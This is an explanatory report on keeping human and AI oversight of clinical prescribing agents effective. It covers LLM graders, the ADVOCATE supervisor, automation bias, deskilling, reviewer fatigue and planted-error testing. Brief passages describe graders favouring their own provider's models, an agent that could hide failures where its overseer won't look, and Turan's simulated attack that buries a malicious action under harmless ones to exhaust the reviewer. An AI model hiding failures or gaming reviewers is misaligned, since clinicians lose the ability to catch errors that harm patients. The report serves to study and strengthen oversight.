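The hospital can begin by running the new model on stored cases. Suppose it reruns 2,000 apixaban renewals and the new model's decision differs from the old model's in 40. Clinicians need to judge only those 40 to find out which model did better on this set, since both models made the same decision in the rest. Some stored cases should contain known dangers, such as a patient who describes bleeding in unusual words.

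Stored cases are less useful for testing conversations, because they contain answers to the old model's questions. If the new model no longer asks about falls, a stored conversation may still mention a fall and so hide the change. People playing patients, or software that simulates patients, can reveal it. The hospital could then have the new model propose renewals for real requests without sending them, and afterwards return to the review rate it used at launch.

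To check whether an update has made an agent less safe, a hospital must know that the update happened. The FDA lets manufacturers agree in advance how they will change an AI device, but *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* considers these plans better suited to planned, limited changes than to unexpected shifts in the behaviour of large general-purpose models. A hospital can require notice of updates in its contract. It can also run the same test cases every night, so that a sudden change in the answers would reveal an unannounced update.

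### Can another AI system do the checking?

Clinicians can read only a small share of an agent's cases, but a second language model can grade every case against written criteria. Suppose the grader flags 80% of the agent's serious errors and wrongly flags 5% of sound renewals. In the month with 20 errors, it would flag 16 of them and 499 sound renewals. Clinicians who reviewed all 515 flagged cases would read about as many as before, but would see 16 errors instead of one.

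Whether real graders are this good depends on what they grade. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies of AI graders. Thirteen of the studies reported simple agreement with experts, which ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. Graders generally did better on narrow questions, such as whether a hospital summary matched the record, than on open-ended ones, such as the quality of counselling. Of the 54 studies on clinical decision support, only eight concerned treatment and five concerned safety and quality.

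When errors are rare, a grader can have high agreement with reviewers and still be useless. A grader that approved every renewal would agree with a perfect reviewer 99.8% of the time and never find an error. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Ten of the studies reported kappas between 0.59 and 0.88. A hospital would learn more by planting errors and measuring how many of them the grader flags and how many sound cases it flags by mistake.

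Clinicians also disagree with one another, and some AI graders match clinicians' judgments about as closely as other clinicians do. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a panel of AI graders agreed with the original expert panels more closely than a second group of human experts did, although that group rescored only 30 cases. *PatientAgentBench* found that its graders came within one point of clinicians in 79% to 93% of ratings, about as close as clinicians came to each other. Agreement was lowest on clinical safety, but the graders were usually stricter than the clinicians.

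AI graders can also agree with clinicians on average yet never recognise a particular kind of failure. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) had three AI graders and two physicians judge 95 simulated emergency consultations. The graders and physicians agreed almost perfectly on whether the model had given in to the patient. One physician also classed 5% of the conversations as avoidance and the other 11%, but the AI graders never used that category. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites research by Williams and colleagues in which the best of five graders reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. It concludes that hospitals and researchers should validate a grader separately for each criterion.

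Omissions seem especially difficult to detect. DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, asked three models to identify medical answers that left out something important. The models did little better than chance. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers using the models, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers. Even when a model and a clinician agreed that an answer was incomplete, their reasons matched fully only a quarter of the time. The best of the three was GPT-5 Mini, a small and now old model.

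More recent models also had trouble with missing information. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations and checked whether four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, responded with suitable caution. In a sample of 50 responses, the AI graders approved between 66% and 84%, while two independent clinicians approved 52% and 70%. How lenient the graders look therefore depends partly on which clinician they are compared with. A hospital would do better to base its standard for a grader on several clinicians' judgements.

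### Shared errors

Li and colleagues warn that a grader may miss an agent's errors when both models come from the same family, because such models often have similar training data and gaps in knowledge. Afrasyab found that graders tended to favour models from their own provider, even after accounting for each grader's overall leniency. Excluding graders from a model's own provider changed which model appeared safest.

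Adding graders helps only if they make different mistakes. Two graders that each miss 20% of errors will both miss only 4% if their misses are independent, but 20% if they miss the same errors. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) evaluated responses to users showing signs of psychosis. A majority vote of three models agreed with the human consensus about as well as the best single model did (kappa of 0.74 versus 0.75).

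Ghafouri's rule-based checker likewise added more than extra AI judges did, so a hospital should probably combine a grader from a different provider with fixed rules. It should also give the grader information the agent did not use, such as telephone notes and later emergency visits.

### ADVOCATE's supervisory agent

The US government is paying for a more ambitious version of this idea. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a federal research funder, announced the ADVOCATE programme on 13 January 2026, according to the American Hospital Association (2026). The programme aims to develop agents for heart disease that can change medications and appointments by themselves. ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE* page describes an AI "overseer" that would monitor these agents after hospitals start using them.

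ARPA-H has since chosen the teams for the four-year, $62.7 million programme. Atman Health, Tempus AI and Updoc will build agents for patients with heart failure, and Stanford University will build the supervisor. Stanford's system has three stages, each using more computing power than the last. The first filters out unusual cases, the second applies fixed rules, and the third is an auditing agent that investigates a case in depth and gives reasons people can inspect for each finding. ARPA-H wants the supervisor to work for any disease and to detect unsafe recommendations in real time.

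A supervisor of this kind would partly answer Goodman and Morgan's objection that human overseers depend on the agent to recognise its own difficult cases. However, if only suspicious cases reach the auditing agent, it will never examine errors that the first two stages don't flag. Sending it a random sample of the remaining cases would reduce this risk, but clinicians would still need to check a sample of the supervisor's approvals.

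The awards pay for development, so nobody yet knows how many unsafe changes the supervisor will catch. Kaiser Permanente plans to run the heart-failure agents first in shadow mode (alongside normal care without affecting it) and then in randomised trials. ARPA-H has hired the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory as an independent evaluator. The evaluators could plant dangerous dose changes in otherwise ordinary cases and count how many reach the third stage.

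## What happens to clinicians when approving an agent's work becomes routine?

Even if an AI supervisor works well, clinicians will still read some of the agent's prescriptions, and nearly all of those will be sound. A physician might review 500 renewals and find one serious error. The formula for deciding when a review is worthwhile assumes that clinicians catch a fixed share of errors, but that share may fall as the work becomes routine.

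### Why reviewers miss errors

People pay less attention to a source that is usually right. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency arises mainly when people have other work to do at the same time. They drew on flight-simulation experiments in which volunteers did some tasks by hand while an automated system monitored the engines for faults. The volunteers missed many more of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it kept changing. Complacency largely disappeared when watching the system was their only task.

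A physician who approves renewals between appointments is in much the same position as those volunteers. Checking less is partly sensible, since the physician can't spend the same minute on a sound renewal and on another patient. It becomes dangerous if an update makes the agent worse and the physician doesn't check more.

Watching for rare events is also tiring. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about operators of automated industrial plants, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argues that even a highly motivated person can watch a nearly uneventful display effectively for only about half an hour (quoted in Colyer, 2020). The claim rests on vigilance studies that Mackworth published in 1950, in which volunteers watched a pointer move around a dial and reported its occasional double steps.

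The half-hour limit applies most directly to supervisory monitoring, such as a nurse watching a screen overnight while an agent adjusts insulin. A physician working through a queue of renewals has to act on each one, but repeated approvals can also tire people. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which an agent keeps asking for permission to continue and its users stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

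Errors are harder to find when they are rare, even without automation. In a 2013 experiment at a breast screening service, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the radiologists' ordinary work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%. People seem to demand stronger evidence before they report something they seldom see.

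If a hospital tests its reviewers on renewals of which one in three is wrong, it will probably overestimate their catch rate in ordinary work, where one in 500 is wrong.

Frequent false warnings cause a different problem, because people learn that warnings are usually wrong. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, summarises a later evaluation covering 38,455 hospital stays. About 88% of the alerts were false, and the model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases.

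That evaluation did not measure how often clinicians dismissed the alerts. But a 2017 primary care study by Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians became less likely to accept reminders as they received more of them, especially repeated ones. Nurses' overrides of infusion pump alerts fit the same pattern. If an agent escalates too many harmless requests, physicians could likewise get used to approving escalated cases without much thought, even though those are the cases the agent rated most doubtful.

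These causes can act together, but they need different remedies. A break may help a tired physician, but the agent's errors will still be rare.

### Experiments with wrong advice

*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* describes two kinds of error that automation bias can cause. In errors of commission, a clinician follows incorrect advice, and in errors of omission, a clinician fails to act because the system gave no prompt. For example, a clinician might sign an order for a tenfold overdose that the agent drafted, or overlook a patient's fall because the agent didn't flag it.

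Software errors misled clinicians long before language models existed. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious disease consultations, cites a study of electrocardiograms in which software had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in 10% of cases the patient received unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and anticoagulants. In another study it cites, wrong alerts from electronic prescribing software increased prescribing errors overall.

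The best-known experiment with medical AI is a mammography study that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product, but which the researchers had prepared. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong. Sánchez gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

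| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures probably exaggerate the harm from wrong suggestions, because the right ones may have raised scores above what the radiologists would have scored alone. The readings also had no consequences for patients. On the other hand, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, which gave the radiologists far more reason for suspicion than a good product would.

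A smaller study tested errors of omission. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. In a clinical agent, an omission may be more worrying than a bad suggestion, because the reviewer has nothing on the screen to disagree with. But the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, and ten readers is a small sample.

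*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. The physicians could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with their usual references. One group's recommendations were unaltered. For the other group, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

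Physicians given unaltered advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Their preferred diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. Only three of the six cases contained errors, so the effect on those cases was probably larger. If the other three were unaffected, the 14-point difference in reasoning scores implies a drop of about 28 points on the flawed ones. Nobody had told the physicians to rely on the model, but about 70% chose to consult it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

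*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a follow-up trial with 72 physicians and a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. Both groups received wrong advice in three of six cases, so the trial does not show how much harm the advice did. But physicians who also saw cues about how far to trust each recommendation scored 7.6 points higher, which suggests the others accepted errors they could have caught.

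Sánchez describes an experiment in which researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent in both cases, which suggests that part of the problem is how clinicians take advice in general. But an agent, unlike a person, can give the same wrong advice to every physician in a hospital on the same day.

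The recent trials all used invented cases or test sets, and clinicians may be more careful with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in live care, looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments into their notes. The researchers could do little better than chance at distinguishing notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who did not. They also found no significant differences between the two groups in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans.

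They call this compelling evidence that the doctors did not adopt the chatbot's output directly. The evidence is reassuring, but copying would be hard to detect if the chatbot usually reached the same conclusion as the doctor. The analysis also doesn't show what the doctors did when the chatbot was wrong, so it doesn't give a catch rate.

### Do experience and training protect reviewers?

Experience helps clinicians resist wrong AI suggestions, but not enough to rely on. In the mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, yet still rated more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions incorrectly. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often, and that people defer more when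 an answer is hard to check. Parasuraman and Manzey's earlier conclusion about automation in general was less hopeful. They found complacency in experts as well as novices, and found that simple practice did not overcome it.

A hospital should consider which field a reviewer has experience in. A cardiologist may recognise a wrong apixaban dose at once but not a wrong dose of an epilepsy drug. Even a senior reviewer can't take account of information they don't have, such as a fall recorded only in a telephone note.

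The evidence on training is less clear than the title of Qazi and colleagues' trial suggests. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Flawed advice still lowered their scores, so the course did not fully protect them. But as Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained comparison group. The course might have halved the effect or done nothing. The 2026 trial has the same limitation, since all its physicians had also received AI training.

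### When clinicians reject good advice

Clinicians can also trust a system too little. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, compared physicians who used conventional references with physicians who also had GPT-4. According to Sánchez, the trial included 50 physicians, and the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. On these cases, physicians would probably have done better by copying the model's answers than by using their own judgement.

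The trial shows that access to a more accurate system doesn't necessarily make a physician more accurate. The researchers suggested several explanations, including that the physicians wrote poor prompts, held on to their first diagnosis, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. They tested none of these, so the trial doesn't prove that the physicians rejected good advice.

Reluctance to use AI may also explain some results in colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found that polyp-detection software did not help experienced doctors find more polyps. They suggest these doctors may have been less enthusiastic about a tool meant to improve their performance. Some endoscopists also disliked its sound alerts, and false markings could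 be exhausting.

Clinicians reviewing a prescribing agent's work can affect many more patients by rejecting sound prescriptions than by approving faulty ones. Suppose they review all 10,000 renewals in a month, including 20 with serious errors. If they catch half the errors, they protect ten patients. If they also wrongly reject 1% of the sound renewals, they delay treatment for about 100 others. Most of those delays may be harmless, but one could be serious for someone who has run out of apixaban. A hospital that measures only how many errors its reviewers catch would encourage them to reject anything doubtful.

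Clinicians in the same clinic, or even a single clinician, can trust an agent too much in some tasks and too little in others. A physician may approve the agent's routine renewals without reading them and dismiss its warnings because most are false. In both cases, the physician relies on the agent's usual record and gives too little weight to the individual patient.

### Losing the skill to judge the agent

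A physician who has lost the relevant skill cannot catch an error just by looking more carefully, as a complacent one could. Bainbridge argued that operators develop their understanding of a process mainly through use and feedback, which automation takes away. They are then left with the tasks the designer could not automate. An agent that renews all the straightforward prescriptions and escalates the rest would leave clinicians with the hardest cases and little everyday practice.

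Operators also need recent knowledge of the process they are taking over. At some plants, they came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before starting manual work to get a feel for how the process was behaving. A nurse who has to take over an insulin infusion at 2 a.m. does not have that time. Strauch (2017), in *Ironies of Automation*, revisited Bainbridge's paper after more than three decades of research and accident investigations and concluded that the problems it described remained unsolved.

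The most discussed medical evidence comes from Poland. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four centres that introduced polyp-detecting software in late 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the software was on, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

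The measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The rate was 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) before the software arrived and 22.4% (145 of 648) in examinations done without it afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had been practising for nearly 28 years on average, so they had already learned to find polyps unaided.

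Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had come to rely on the software and were less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when using AI. But the study was observational, and other things changed too. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382.

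The second group of patients may therefore have had fewer adenomas to find. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they could only partly adjust for the reason for the examination, which was unknown for 37% of patients. The centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls, possibly because those rates had been unusually high by chance.

Examinations with the software on add to the doubt. Their detection rate was 25.3%, higher than the 22.4% without AI but lower than the 28.4% before the software arrived. If the patients were similar and the software helped, the rate with AI should have been at least 28.4%. The doctors may have searched less carefully even with the software on, or these patients may have had fewer adenomas. The shortfall from the earlier period was also small enough to be due to chance.

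Budzyń and colleagues conclude from the same figures that AI may have looked useful in earlier randomised trials partly because exposure to it had made doctors worse in the comparison examinations. A much larger study in the US Veterans Health Administration weakens that explanation. AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports on more than 334,000 colonoscopies in a trial that randomised groups of examinations, not individual patients. Detection rose by 4 percentage points at the facilities that adopted AI and fell slightly at the comparison sites, which did not use it. Lost skill from using AI on other days is therefore unlikely to explain the difference. The study doesn't show how well doctors at the AI sites would have done without AI.

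Some doctors accept the Polish figures but question the word "deskilling". In a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose "skill reallocation" instead. When a tool reliably does part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and can turn to other parts, such as inspecting the bowel's blind spots. They consider this unsafe only if the institution fails to preserve the skills that people need when the automation is missing or wrong. An institution that uses agents would have to preserve many of the skills the agents have taken over, because clinicians need them to judge the agents' work. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for proper trials.

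### Other colonoscopy studies

Pedersen and colleagues ran a prospective trial in Norway from November 2021 to June 2025. One of them, Mori, also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

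| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. The rate after AI did not differ significantly from the rate before it in either group, but the trial was too small to rule out a meaningful loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is compatible with a true fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. In addition, three of the less experienced doctors performed only 14 to 25 examinations each in the last phase.

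The two studies measured skill at different times. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may disappear after doctors stop using AI. That would reassure a hospital that permanently withdraws an agent, but it would be less reassuring if an agent failed suddenly, because the clinicians taking over would have been relying on it until then.

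A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025), was more encouraging. It followed one centre from 2021 to 2023, with AI in half of the examination rooms. Its analysis of 4,712 matched patients found no decline in adenoma detection when doctors worked without AI. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before the software arrived improved even in examinations without it, while the others showed no significant change.

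These doctors, like the Polish ones, were still using AI in other examinations, so a break from using it cannot explain the different result. But three years is long enough for doctors to improve through ordinary practice, which could have hidden a loss of skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial that welcomes the findings, notes that the research team included developers of the software and that the study covered only one centre.

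The colonoscopy studies therefore disagree, and none shows that routine use of AI permanently destroys skill. It is also uncertain whether they apply to clinical agents. An endoscopist using AI still guides the camera and inspects the bowel, while a physician who approves an agent's prescription renewals may stop making prescribing decisions from scratch. That physician could lose more skill than the endoscopist, or less if they still prescribe for other patients every day. Sánchez searched four databases up to August 2026 and found no direct evidence on loss of unassisted skill outside colonoscopy.

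### Months of approvals

The automation bias trials show little about how a reviewer changes over time. Physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial worked for 75 minutes, and the radiologists in the 2023 experiment read 50 mammograms. These trials show that clinicians can follow wrong advice within a single session, but not whether the share of errors a physician catches falls over months (say, from 70% in January to 40% in June), levels off, or recovers after the physician notices a serious error. The colonoscopy studies lasted longer but measured detection without AI, not the ability to catch an AI system's mistakes.

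In a position paper published in August 2026, Mitchell and colleagues argue that prolonged "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces more plans, reasoning and intermediate steps than a person can read, so the user takes shortcuts, such as treating the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do. As the agent takes over more of the task, the user practises less and knows less about the current situation. This leaves the user least prepared for the unusual cases in which human judgement matters most.

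The paper contains no new experiments. Much of its evidence about agents comes from software developers, including their own accounts of struggling to stay engaged. It also cites early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, a very different task from checking a prescription. The argument is plausible, but its broad conclusion goes beyond the clinical evidence, especially since the Norwegian and Japanese studies found no clear loss of skill.

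Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They also doubt that people can adapt quickly enough, because agents' abilities are changing so fast. Their argument is stronger for an agent with wide access to a hospital's records than for one that only renews prescriptions, because a renewal has the same few parts every time and a physician could learn which ones tend to go wrong.

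Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and activity logs would help, but not that they would solve the problem, as others expect. A tired reviewer may not read them, and a fluent explanation can increase trust in a wrong answer. They also reject the view that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. Developers often train models on human approval, which is a poor guide to quality if the people giving it have stopped looking carefully.

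Mitchell and colleagues' most original concern is a feedback loop between the reviewer and the agent. Suppose a developer retrains a prescribing agent on physicians' decisions. A tired physician approves 300 renewals without opening the charts, and the developer counts them as 300 successes. If short, confident summaries win approval faster than summaries that list doubts, training will favour the confident ones, even if nobody intends it, and the next physician will have even less reason to open the chart. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that an agent able to predict what its overseer won't inspect could hide its failures.

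They present the loop as a possibility and do not show it happening in a hospital. But approvals can mislead people even if no developer uses them for training. Doctronic must send Utah monthly agreement figures, and a rise in them could mean that the agent has improved or that physicians have stopped checking.

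## What keeps human review effective over months and years?

A physician who approves 300 renewals without opening a chart does not protect patients, even if the hospital requires human review of every case. In a 2026 commentary in npj Digital Medicine, van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen argue that a clinician's involvement is not enough for meaningful oversight. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises their four conditions for reviewers: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene. They recommend that hospitals build these conditions into how they buy, run and retire a system, instead of relying on each clinician's vigilance.

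### Testing the four conditions

These conditions are easy to write into a policy, but a hospital also needs ways to check whether they hold on an ordinary working day.

| Condition | Possible test | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Ask reviewers which records the agent reads and when it should stop | They assume that it reads telephone notes |
| Time | Compare the hours on the rota with the number of cases, and log how often reviewers open the chart | Half of all reviews take less than 20 seconds |
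| Authority | Follow up a sample of rejected orders and ask reviewers in private about pressure to approve | Reviewers must justify a rejection but never an approval |
| Ability to intervene | Run a drill, including at night, in which a reviewer has to stop one order and pause the agent | Only a manager who has gone home can pause it |

Reviewers have to know more about an agent than about software that only gives advice. Mache and colleagues suggest that reviewers may need to understand what state the agent is in, what it has already done, what it will do next and what would make it stop. A hospital could test this understanding by pausing a case halfway through and asking the reviewer to predict the agent's next step.

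Enough time is the condition for effective review that a hospital is most likely to undermine by accident. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on healthcare quality, points out that organisations often introduce AI tools to reduce mental effort, and that clinicians may review the output less carefully to get that benefit. If the business case for an agent assumes that each review takes 20 seconds, the hospital has limited how carefully its clinicians can read the output.

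A reviewer can have the authority to intervene without being able to do so in time. For example, a pharmacist may have the right to reject an order but see it only after the patient has collected the tablets. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, therefore asks for both the authority and the technical means to adapt or deactivate a system. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* adds that clinicians must be able to continue working safely when the system is unavailable. A hospital can test this by switching the agent off for a planned afternoon.

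### How many hours does review take?

Suppose an agent receives 1,000 requests a day and a careful review takes three minutes. Reviewing every request would take 50 hours of clinician time a day. Reviewing only the 25% that the agent escalates would take 12.5 hours. If each clinician reviews for five hours a day, the hospital would need ten clinicians for full review and two or three for the escalated cases.

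The real saving is probably smaller, because escalated cases tend to be the difficult ones. At six minutes each, reviewing 250 of them takes 25 hours. The hospital also needs to review a random sample of the 750 cases the agent did not escalate. A 5% sample, at three minutes per case, adds nearly two hours.

The same arithmetic can show that a hospital has promised more review than its staff can do properly. If it rosters ten hours of clinician time and requires review of all 1,000 requests, each request gets an average of 36 seconds. That may be enough time to read the agent's summary but not to check the patient's chart for a recent fall.

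### Can more review make care less safe?

The formula for deciding when a review pays treats the catch rate as fixed, but the catch rate may fall as the number of reviews rises. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this for agents that run computer commands. The simulated reviewer works perfectly up to a certain number of reviews, called the capacity (*C*), and then tires. The chance of catching a dangerous action at review number *n* is

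*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*)).

Software called the guard scores each action for risk and escalates those above a threshold to the reviewer. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, 80% of them at the 35th and only 20% from the 65th onwards. Dangerous actions go ahead without review if the threshold is too high, and the reviewer is exhausted by the time one arrives if it is too low.

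Turan ran the model on 125 actions, such as deleting files or deploying code, and varied the threshold.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions that got through at that rate | Dangerous actions that got through when the guard escalated everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating every action was worse than escalating at the best rate, whatever the reviewer's capacity. But capacity mattered more than the escalation rate. A reviewer with a capacity of 50 who saw every action let through 39% of the dangerous ones, fewer than a reviewer with a capacity of 10 or 25 at the best rate. A hospital with tired reviewers should therefore consider adding staff before it raises the escalation threshold.

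No human reviewers took part in Turan's study, and the drop in safety follows directly from the assumption that reviewers tire. Turan acknowledges both points and proposes a study with real people to measure the fatigue curve. In the model, reviewers also start out perfect and never recover during breaks.

The best escalation rates in the table would not suit a hospital. Turan counted 83 of the 125 actions as dangerous, so even a perfect guard would have escalated 66% of all actions. If one renewal in 500 is seriously wrong, the safest escalation rate is probably far lower.

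The model does show how a flood of routine cases could hide a dangerous one. In another simulation, an attacker placed one malicious action behind a series of harmless ones. When the guard escalated 88% of routine actions, the malicious one got past the reviewer 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. When the guard escalated 26%, the attack did not succeed until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions. A similar flood could happen in a hospital without an attacker. If a software upgrade blanked the allergy field, an agent might escalate hundreds of sound renewals in one morning, putting them all in the queue ahead of a patient who has reported bleeding. Sorting the queue by urgency would help, as would an alarm that brings in more reviewers when the queue grows unusually fast.

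### Physicians overseeing AMIE

Google's AMIE is a conversational system that interviews patients and proposes diagnoses. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested whether physicians could oversee it without following each conversation live. Their version, guardrailed AMIE (g-AMIE), questions the patient by text but is not allowed to give individual medical advice. It then writes a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. Later, a primary care physician reads both alongside the full transcript, edits them, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. This is a system of prior approval, since the patient receives no advice until the physician signs off.

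Actors played patients in 60 invented scenarios. In each scenario, g-AMIE, an early-career physician, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant separately interviewed the patient, and none of them was allowed to give advice. The overseeing physicians did not know who had conducted the interview, and a separate group of physicians rated the results.

Overseeing g-AMIE took about 40% less physician time than a full consultation by text had taken in an earlier study. At that rate, a physician with time for 30 consultations could oversee about 50 by g-AMIE. The two times come from different studies, though, so differences in cases or physicians could explain part of the reduction.

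g-AMIE and its overseers also produced work that was rated higher than that of the human groups and their overseers. The leading diagnosis was correct in 82% of g-AMIE's scenarios, compared with 53% for the early-career physicians and 63% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Vedadi and colleagues warn that this was not a fair comparison, because the clinicians had no training in this unusual way of working.

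Raters found little measurable benefit from physicians' oversight of g-AMIE. Physicians' edits improved the quality of its diagnoses in about 7% of scenarios and reduced it in 22%. The raters also judged that physicians had failed to edit the patient message appropriately in 43% of cases.

The review may still have been useful despite these results. The overseers consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had invented, and their edits tended to improve the follow-up plans. They often added a recommendation for more urgent care, which the ratings may not have captured well. g-AMIE's diagnoses were already good, so edits had more room to make them worse than better. All the researchers work for Alphabet, Google's parent company, but they reported the disappointing results plainly.

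The study does not give a catch rate, because nobody planted known errors. It also cannot show how the physicians would have worked after six months, but it does suggest what might wear them down. They found reviewing effortful, probably in part because g-AMIE's notes were much longer than the clinicians' notes, and they often cut its explanations. They could reject a message, but in interviews some also wanted more ways to contact the patient or escalate care.

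### Planting known errors

Airports check whether screeners are still looking by using software that adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag and records whether the screener reports it. They do this in about 1–4% of images, according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023). The share of planted threats that a screener detects, which is equivalent to a catch rate, averaged 88% at the European airport studied in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). At many airports, screeners whose detection rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

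A hospital could test its reviewers by copying past prescription renewals, doubling the doses and putting the copies in the review queue. The share that reviewers caught would show how often they catch such errors during ordinary work.

Planted errors may also make reviewers better at finding real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to search for rare letters among similar shapes. In one experiment with 32 students, planting extra targets raised the share of rare targets they found from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant rise in false alarms. The extra targets seem to help by making targets feel more common, so the benefit does not depend only on feedback.

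The benefit did not extend to a kind of target the researchers never planted. If a hospital plants only wrong doses, its reviewers may become better at spotting wrong doses but no better at noticing a fall mentioned in a telephone note. The hospital therefore needs a varied and changing set of planted errors, including omissions. It should also expect smaller gains than the students', because the researchers planted a target in a quarter of the trials, while a hospital would be more likely to plant errors in 1% or 2% of cases.

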